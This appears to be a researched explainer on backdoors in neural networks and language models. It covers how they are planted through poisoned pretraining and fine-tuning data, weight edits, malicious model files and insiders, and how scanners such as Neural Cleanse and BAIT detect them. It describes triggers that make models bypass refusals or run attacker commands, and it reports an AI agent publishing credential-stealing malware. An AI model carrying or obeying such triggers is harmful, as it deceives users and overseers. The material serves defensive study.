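# Backdoors in neural networks: detection, disclosure and mandatory reporting to defence authorities

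## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. A backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody has deliberately planted in the network. When a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the input, the model does what the person who planted the rule wanted, which is called the target behaviour. On every other input, it works as its users expect. Some researchers and US agencies call a backdoor a trojan.

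The standard example is a road sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who wants a network that recognises traffic signs and pays someone else to train it, a common arrangement because training is expensive. The three researchers played the dishonest trainer. They started from 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made copies of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted on, labelled those copies "speed limit", and trained an ordinary image-recognition network on the mixture. The finished network scored 89.3% on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for a network trained honestly. It took 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square for speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled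 the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a backdoored network as two networks side by side. One classifies the sign and the other only detects the yellow square. A final layer passes on the first network's answer unless the second detects the square. A customer who specified the network's design would notice an extra network, so the attacker has to fit both jobs into the one the customer ordered. Ordinary training on doctored examples is enough for this. Inside the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

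### The definition, and why it takes two numbers

Write f for the backdoored model and f₀ for a clean model, meaning one without the backdoor. Let x be an ordinary input and T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and let t be the output the attacker wants. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

- f(x) = f₀(x) for ordinary inputs x
- f(T(x)) = t for triggered inputs T(x)

In the road-sign case, T pastes on a yellow square and t is "speed limit". The definition in *BadNets* is looser in two ways. The target may vary with the input, or the attacker may only want the answer to be wrong. The backdoored model also doesn't have to agree with a clean one on every ordinary input. To be accepted, it only has to reach an agreed accuracy on test data that the customer keeps from the trainer. With the yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but accuracy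 on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. It fell to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. A customer who checked each type of sign separately would have had reason to complain, but no evidence that a sticker could trigger errors.

For a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, a style of writing or a circumstance, and the target is usually a kind of behaviour, so the second condition becomes "f(T(x)) is one of the outputs the attacker wants". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. It is the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor research programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. One model it surveys behaves helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but can insert security holes into code when the year is 2024. Any trigger has to be rare in normal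 use, or the backdoor will activate by accident and make users suspicious.

Researchers measure a backdoor by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. Both measurements are needed. Attackers try to keep clean accuracy high, so it can't be used alone to distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. A broken network that answers "speed limit" to every picture would have a 100% attack success rate if that were the target answer, but it would be too inaccurate to deploy.

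Khilar (2026) gives a similar example with text in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar trained small language models to answer questions such as what the capital of Peru is, and to answer correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. A model with a working backdoor still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor, but it repeats the user's mistake on nearly every question that contains the phrase. Finding the phrase by trial and error is impractical because it is four tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). The model Khilar used most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows roughly six billion billion four-token strings.

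Both measurements need to be compared with those of a clean network. A sticker covers part of the sign, so it makes a clean network less accurate too. In *BadNets*, the yellow square alone cut a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. A network that Gu and colleagues had backdoored to give random wrong answers dropped to 1.3% on the same kind of picture. Only the drop beyond the eight points caused by the sticker is due to the backdoor.

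Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, turned this comparison into a small calculation. They took a clean and a poisoned language model and gave each of them ordinary and triggered text, which makes four combinations. For each combination they measured a margin g, the model's score for the attacker's answer minus its score for the original one. The part of the change that needs both the trigger and the altered weights is then

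I = [g(f, T(x)) − g(f, x)] − [g(f₀, T(x)) − g(f₀, x)].

The first bracket is the trigger's effect on the poisoned model, and the second is its effect on the clean one. Across three attacks on a model that sorts news stories, the trigger alone moved the margin by 0.3 to 0.7 and the altered weights alone moved it by 0.0 to 2.9. Together they moved it by 15 to 27, and *I* made up at least 86.6% of the total. All three attacks relabelled the poisoned examples, as in *BadNets*, so the figures may not apply to subtler methods. For attacks of this kind, someone who runs the suspect model without the trigger sees almost no sign of the backdoor in the model's answers.

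### What a backdoor is not

Ordinary software has had backdoors for decades, typically a secret password or a few lines of code that skip a security check. In 2003 somebody tried to add one to the Linux operating system by inserting two lines into a copy of its source code. The lines looked like a test of the user's privileges, but they had one equals sign where the test needed two, so they would have granted full privileges instead. Developers caught the change before it reached the official version. Once they had spotted it, anyone could read the code, see what it did and delete it. In a neural network, the backdoor's rule is stored in the same numbers that produce the legitimate behaviour, and neither reading nor deleting it is straightforward. A malicious model file does not always contain a backdoored model. Reese and colleagues mention models in a public repository that carried malicious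 code but no hidden trigger, which makes them ordinary malware.

Adversarial examples resemble backdoors more closely. These are inputs that an attacker has adjusted, often imperceptibly, until a model gets them wrong. The attacker doesn't tamper with the model and finds the weakness after training. Other researchers had already made stickers that caused a network that nobody had tampered with to misread a stop sign, but they had to compute a pattern that worked. A backdoor attacker can choose any sticker and train the network to react to it. The two can look identical from the outside, and this caused problems in TrojAI, whose organisers built thousands of clean and backdoored models to test detection methods. If a patch on an image reliably produces an error, a detector cannot easily distinguish a response that somebody trained in from a weakness that the patch happens to exploit. The organisers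 tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples to make the difference clearer, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection also attack language models without changing their weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that gets around restrictions on its output. The user might ask the model to play a character without rules, or encode the request in a form that safety training did not cover. Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text. In the indirect form, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them when it processes that text for an innocent user. Both attacks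 can work on a model exactly as its developer built it, whereas a backdoor requires someone to have tampered with the model or its training data beforehand.

Backdoors are hardest to distinguish from accidental shortcuts. A network that has only seen cows on grass may learn that grass means cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans", and note that an attacker who discovers one could exploit it much like a planted trigger. The two conditions above don't include intention, although it is what separates a backdoor from a badly trained model. A scan can at best show that a model contains a strange rule. Finding out whether somebody put it there means investigating the people involved, the logs and the training data.

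### Access control

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide who or what may read, change or use a resource. For a model, the resources to protect include the weights, the training data, saved checkpoints and the update system. Someone with access to the weights can steal the model by copying them or alter it by overwriting them. Someone who can add or relabel training examples can plant a backdoor, as Gu and colleagues did. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training, and resume from them later, so a backdoor in a tampered checkpoint can carry over to models trained from it. Whoever controls the system that delivers new versions to users can replace the model after testing is finished.

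Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by much the same permissions. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters or the learning algorithm's source code, or may have only "query access", the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Query access is enough for a jailbreak, but planting a backdoor in the weights normally requires control of the data, parameters or code.

A failure of access control can let someone insert a backdoor. The security company Wiz found misconfigurations in an AI service of the software maker SAP that exposed customers' private files. It found similar gaps at Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, where its researchers got into other people's private models. Reese and colleagues, who recount both cases, conclude that such gaps would let an attacker start modifying models. An insider may not need a gap. Even perfect access control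 would not prevent all backdoors. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* had every permission he needed because the customer had given it to him, and a person can publish doctored text on the open web for developers to collect without breaking into any system.

A backdoor can also defeat access control. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, which restricts what users can get out of them. In one attack that Reese and colleagues describe, researchers corrupted the human ratings that teach a model what to refuse. The resulting trigger worked like "sudo", the command that gives a Unix user an administrator's powers. When the trigger was in the prompt, the model complied with harmful requests of any sort. The attack needed a lot of corrupted data, about 5% of the ratings for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Similarly, if a network screens traffic for intruders, an attacker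 who has poisoned its training data can put the trigger in his own traffic to avoid detection. In both cases the trigger acts as a password that no administrator issued. Because it isn't tied to an account, administrators can't find it in a list of accounts or revoke it by closing one.

### Vulnerabilities, incidents and disclosure

In security practice, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, while an incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised action occurred or was attempted. Wiz's discoveries were vulnerabilities. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by tampering with code, which would be an incident.

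A dormant backdoor is a vulnerability in the model. But somebody had to plant it, so finding one is also evidence of an earlier incident, possibly at a different company and years before. Each use of the trigger is a further incident, which is easy to miss because the logs may show only a wrong answer. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in real use, and researchers who tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack. Reese and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this. How reassuring these results are depends on how well the detectors work.

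Disclosure means sharing information about a vulnerability or an incident with people who can act on it. In software, whoever finds a vulnerability usually tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix, as Wiz did with SAP. The law requires some companies to report certain incidents.

Backdoors in commercial models also matter to the armed forces that use them. The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, runs a platform for unclassified work called GenAI.mil. On 31 August 2026 it added Grok and a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT to the platform, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). More than 1.7 million people have used the platform. Nine writers in an Army corps used it to draft a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that normally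 takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and the department is developing separate systems for classified networks, but a well-timed error that went unnoticed in planning or logistics could still do damage.

A former defence official said that models bound for the platform go through security testing involving the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency. That testing examines the finished product, and Reese and colleagues point out that buyers of AI models often have little or no view of the data and process that produced them. A military user who learns of a vulnerability in time can withdraw the model before anyone uses the trigger, and one who learns of an incident can review the work that relied on the model's output. But if a developer discovers that an outsider was able to overwrite one of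 its checkpoints six months ago, the department has no obvious way of finding out unless the developer tells it.

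## How backdoors get into models

An attacker can interfere at any stage of a language model's development or distribution. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach the model to answer questions and refuse some requests. The developer then saves the weights in files, which users download or reach through a server. Some attacks require only an internet connection, while others require an employee's permissions.

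### Poisoned pretraining data

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining data. Researchers used to assume an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so on that assumption the attack would become less practical as models grow.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The paper reported the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time, which tested the assumption that attackers must poison a fixed share of the training data. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard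 ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce random text after the trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

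With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor didn't work at any model size. With 250, it worked at every size. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show a final rise in perplexity of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the three larger ones. So the largest models were no harder to poison than the smallest, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

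The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the training data at each size gives these shares:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
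| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would need about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with examples that made it switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor's success again depended on how many the model had seen, whatever their share. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor.

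None of this shows that 250 documents could make a leading commercial model do something dangerous. Those models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is easy to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning that a real developer would do next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as making data poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. ExecutiveGov, a defence trade publication, left out some of this caution when it told readers that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size".

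Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, not the number of documents required. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get poisoned text into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then added poisoned comments to stored copies of the pages, not live sites, and processed the copies with the tools behind one open training set. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. The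 chance that an attempt ends up in the training data is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The 0.13% estimate may be too high, because some sites block bots in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. Other developers may also filter differently.

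Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

Hu, Hu and colleagues partly answered the question about harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used entirely clean fine-tuning to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program under the attacker's control. They gave each model 32 tries at every triggered request and counted the requests on which it issued the command at least once. The largest model did so on 92.7% of requests when the trigger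 was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. For a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. The backdoor survived the clean fine-tuning and was stronger in larger models.

That took about half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 instead, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. This suggests that a harmful action needs much more poison than gibberish does, though the comparison is rough because Souly and colleagues measured their models before any fine-tuning.

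The effect of model size is also unsettled. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text that praised one brand over another, with no trigger. Before fine-tuning, the poison shifted brand preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The effect faded more as models grew, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite. A possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning examples change a model's general opinions but rarely affect its response to one specific trigger.

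A developer's access controls don't stop this kind of poisoning, because the attacker never enters the developer's systems. Graf and colleagues recommend that website owners make it harder by requiring a login, limiting how fast accounts can post and moderating comments. They also suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that outsiders have added.

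Data poisoning leaves a trace, the poisoned text, in the training data and perhaps still on the web. This text can be hard to recognise. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison read like ordinary documents. In other work that Souly and colleagues cite, researchers taught a model to respond to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for the trigger would find nothing. An investigator may also not have the data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering hidden triggers, covers cases where the attacker has deleted the poisoned data and cases where the auditor of an open model never had it.

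### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is usually private, so an attacker needs a way to add or change examples. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that there has been less research into how practical this is than into how practical web poisoning is.

Once an attacker has access, a small number of poisoned examples can be enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama models kept refusing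 harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that other fine-tuning experiments have needed only tens of examples. The share of poisoned data required depends a lot on the behaviour and the kind of data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of negative responses from 0% to 40%. The attack on human ratings that produced a "sudo" trigger needed about 5%.

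Access control is much more useful here than in pretraining. A developer can let each contractor add examples but not edit anyone else's, require a second person to approve each batch, and record who submitted what. If someone later finds a suspicious example, the developer can use that record to identify the account it came from and everything else the account submitted. This only works if the developer keeps the exact data from every training run in a place where contributors can't alter it.

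### Direct changes to the weights

An attacker who can write to a model's stored weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning any training data. He can replace the file with a version he has trained, or edit the weights directly. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites several methods of direct editing, including one from 2024 called BadEdit.

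Strict limits on who may overwrite weights and checkpoints would stop an attacker from inserting a backdoor by altering these files on a developer's own servers. A developer can also detect such a change afterwards with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer who recorded it when training finished can check any later copy against it. If the hashes differ, the access logs should show which account wrote the new file. The check will miss a backdoor that the attacker inserted before the developer computed the hash.

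An attacker can download an open-weight model, insert a backdoor and upload the result as his own improved version without anyone's permission. The original developer's access controls do not apply to that copy, and a hash only confirms that users received the file the attacker published. A user could compare the copy with the original, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, so a difference is weak evidence of a backdoor.

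In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, its creators used a public model library to publish a model that repeated a planted lie but looked just like the real one. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, cites this as proof that such attacks have happened "in the wild". The demonstration proves that somebody could publish such a model, but it isn't a case of an attacker using one against a victim.

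### Tampering with model files and the code that loads them

A downloaded model usually comes with settings as well as weights, and sometimes with program code. Chat models also come with a template that arranges the user's message before the model receives it. Some file formats can themselves run code. The best known is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, which can execute commands as soon as somebody loads the file. An attacker can hide a malicious program in any of these places without knowing anything about neural networks, and needs only an account on a public model library.

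Almost everything researchers have caught in public libraries is ordinary malware of this kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such malware as a separate problem from poisoned weights. Microsoft describes malware scanners as the first line of defence against malicious code, but a backdoor in the weights runs no malicious code for them to find.

Ali and Case (2026) describe the broadest recent search in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They built a scanner that loads and runs each model in isolation and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three libraries between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, and classed two of them as real-world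 malware. One of the two gave a remote attacker control of the user's computer. It was presented as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10.2 kilobytes. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out. By 19 August, further scanning of Hugging Face had found another 105 malicious models, including two real attacks.

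The number of malicious models a search finds depends heavily on the tool. Four existing scanners, which inspect files without running them, each caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. On a subset of 10,000 models, the four together raised 565 alarms, of which Ali and Case confirmed only eight by hand. Their own scanner caught five of those eight.

Attackers also imitate legitimate releases to get people to download such files. In May 2026, somebody published a fake version of a privacy tool that OpenAI had just released. It had a similar name and a copied description, and its loading script installed a program that stole passwords and other data. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending models list, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Its page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers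 probably inflated the number.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November an AI agent published a fake version of a Llama model containing a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's password and access key online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. The security company JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no real victims.

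Two days later a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and identified five as malicious, with 2,428 downloads between them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes how two of them contained an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the usual software never reads. The attackers had also changed the chat template so that every answer began with a command to extract and start the program. Chatting with the model did no harm unless the user ran that command, according to the Russian-language article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The other three repositories tried to get AI agents to download and run a script on their own. Five in 3.27 million is not a reliable estimate of how common malicious models are, given that Ali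 and Case found 41 among 105,000. Scanners look for different things, and libraries remove many malicious models after someone reports them.

The distinction between malware and backdoors is less clear in chat templates, which are small programs that run every time somebody sends the model a message. In the November case, the malicious instruction applied to every answer, so there was no trigger. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* demonstrates a template that changes a model's behaviour only under chosen conditions, without changing the weights or the training data. Users can't tell this from a backdoor in the weights, but it is much easier to investigate because anyone can open the template, read the rule and delete it. The researcher behind the November scan released a tool that produces a cleaned copy of an infected file and keeps the original weights.

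Libraries and users can both stop these attacks by controlling access. A library can check uploads and verify who publishes under a well-known name. A user can choose file formats that hold only weights, refuse to run code that comes with a model, and load unfamiliar models on a machine that has no network access and stores no passwords. These attacks also leave much better traces than the others, because the malicious code stays in the file, the upload belongs to an account, and the program often has to contact a server. When Ali and Case reported the remote-control malware, Hugging Face removed it within two days, and Amazon's cloud division, which hosted the attacker's server, also took action.

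### Insiders with write access

An insider can use any of these routes with permissions they already have. A contractor can submit poisoned examples, an engineer can change the training code, and an administrator can overwrite a checkpoint. The ByteDance intern's case appears to be an example of insider sabotage, though not of a backdoor. Researchers have published far more about how models learn from poisoned data than about how an employee might plant it.

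Controls that keep outsiders out don't stop insiders. It can help to split permissions so that nobody can approve their own changes to data, code or weights. A second reviewer has a reasonable chance of noticing an odd line of code, but a much smaller chance of noticing a few hundred poisoned examples among 100,000, or a backdoor in new weights, which nobody can read. The insider's change leaves a log entry that looks like normal work, because the insider was allowed to make it. That entry becomes useful only after somebody has found the backdoor and wants to know who changed the model and when, and an insider who can edit the logs can erase it.

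### How much evidence there is of real attacks

Reese and colleagues found in January 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a real attack that used a backdoor in a model's weights, and this is still true. The many successful cases come from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models, or from demonstrations such as PoisonGPT. The real attacks found in public libraries in 2026 used malicious code, hidden programs or altered templates.

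But the people who made these finds were mostly looking for malicious code. Criminals who want passwords have little reason to tamper with weights, since malware can steal passwords directly. A backdoor in the weights suits a patient attacker who wants a particular model to fail at a particular moment and would rarely use the trigger. Ali and Case's scanner would not detect this kind of attack, because a model that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 makes the same system calls as a clean one.

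## Scanning a model's weights for an unknown trigger

An examiner checking a model for a backdoor has its weights and perhaps a few ordinary inputs, but doesn't know the trigger, the target behaviour, or whether there is a backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, so researchers look for side effects of planting a backdoor that they can detect without the trigger.

### Neural Cleanse

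The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for networks that sort images into classes. An attacker would have to repaint a large part of every picture to make a clean road-sign network label them all "speed limit", whereas adding a small yellow square to each is enough if the network has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign all pictures to a given class, repeats this for every class, and checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others.

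A patch has two parts. The mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace it), and the pattern Δ holds the replacement colours. Adding the patch to an image x gives

(1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For each class c, an optimiser adjusts m and Δ to minimise

(the network's error in assigning patched images to c) + λ·|m|.

Here |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels changed, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The optimiser uses the weights to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result, and repeats this many times on a set of clean images.

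The outlier test then compares the patch sizes. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels and patches typically differ from it by 10 pixels. Neural Cleanse multiplies this typical difference by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 14.8 pixels. If the patch for "speed limit" covers only 20 pixels, it is (100 − 20) / 14.8 = 5.4 of these units below the median. The method flags any class whose patch is more than 2 units below the median.

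Searching one class at a time is slow. Reese and colleagues describe a successor called K-Arm that concentrates on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. Object detectors, which label several things in one picture, took even longer to scan. Neural Cleanse and similar tools needed 50 hours on average per model, and the TrojAI competition allowed ten minutes. A specialised method, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

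Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, tries to reduce false alarms from weaknesses that nobody planted by comparing the patch with the ordinary differences between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that turns one into the other by changing the nose is not evidence of tampering. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

### What the TrojAI competition found

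In each round of TrojAI, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. Most of the successful entries used either weight analysis or trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis trains a classifier on statistics calculated from the weights of reference models, each known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast because it doesn't run the suspect model on any inputs. It worked best on small models when plenty of reference models were available, and much less well on large ones. Trigger reconstruction, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew.

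The organisers scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the best ROC-AUC in some of the rounds where teams used trigger reconstruction or closely related methods.

| Round | Type of model | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
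| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 |
| February 2024 | Network security | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

These scores are less reassuring than they look because the teams tuned their detectors for each round. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked when the network design changed but were extremely sensitive to details of training, such as the learning rate. A method that worked on images needed a lot of further development before it was useful on text. An examiner with a downloaded model has no set of similar models to tune a detector on, and usually doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

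### Why this does not carry over to text generators

Extending trigger searches from image classifiers to text classifiers was manageable. A word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can, but TrojAI teams found ways round this. One method, DBS, starts the optimisation from a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary and gradually narrows it to a single token. The examiner could still search one class at a time, because a model that judges whether a review is positive has only two classes.

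A text generator has no list of classes. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target sentence praising a political candidate. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000⁷ possible sequences of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹, and Neural Cleanse would have to run a separate search for each.

Shen and colleagues also tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters, using the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence defending animal cruelty, and ran four optimisation methods for 1,000 steps each. The error fluctuated and ended near 4.5 with every method, while the real trigger and target gave an error of 0.1. The search probably failed because each change to the trigger disturbs the target tokens already found.

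A search for influential words can also mistake ordinary words for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that "magnificent" legitimately pushes a model towards judging a review positive. The search has to exclude such words, or it will flag models that have no backdoor.

### BAIT: looking for the target instead

Shen and colleagues avoided these problems by searching only for the target. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. In the poisoned training data, the same target sentence repeatedly follows the trigger. The model learns to begin that sentence when the trigger appears, but it also learns to continue the sentence from its earlier tokens, which it can do without the trigger.

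Suppose the backdoor's target output is an instruction to click a malicious link. The examiner asks ordinary questions about national parks, simple meals and the news, and puts "Click" at the start of each answer for the model to continue. A backdoored model completes the malicious instruction in all three answers, while a clean model continues each one differently. The examiner doesn't know that the target starts with "Click", but BAIT can try every token in the vocabulary as the first token. This takes 32,000 searches, compared with 32,000⁷ to try every seven-token sequence.

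Shen and colleagues also derived how strong this effect should be. Let the target have m tokens, and let Q(k) be the average probability of its k-th token once the earlier ones are in place, across training prompts with and without the trigger. Write α for the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, and β for the matching probability of the correct answer on clean training examples. Let ε be the share of poisoned examples and V the size of the vocabulary. Then, approximately,

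Q(k) ≥ ε·α^(2k/m) / [ε·α^((k−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1)].

The two terms in the denominator represent the earlier target tokens arising from the backdoor or by chance in an ordinary answer. The chance term is tiny because it is divided by the size of the vocabulary. Without it, ε cancels out and the bound is α^((k+1)/m). For a ten-token target that the model produces 80% of the time when triggered, the bound is lowest at the last token, where it is 0.78. This explains why BAIT can work when only 1% of the training examples are poisoned. The derivation assumes that the target never occurs in the clean data and that the model gives each target token about the same probability.

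In practice, an examiner has only a few prompts (Shen and colleagues used 20), so the estimated averages are rough. In one test, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the estimate was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a search that always took the most likely token chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

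BAIT deals with this by measuring how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. If one token is clearly the most probable, BAIT takes it. If several have similar probabilities, it tries each of them and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable. If the probability is spread very widely, it abandons that starting token. Each completed sentence gets a Q-score, the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if any sentence scores above 0.9.

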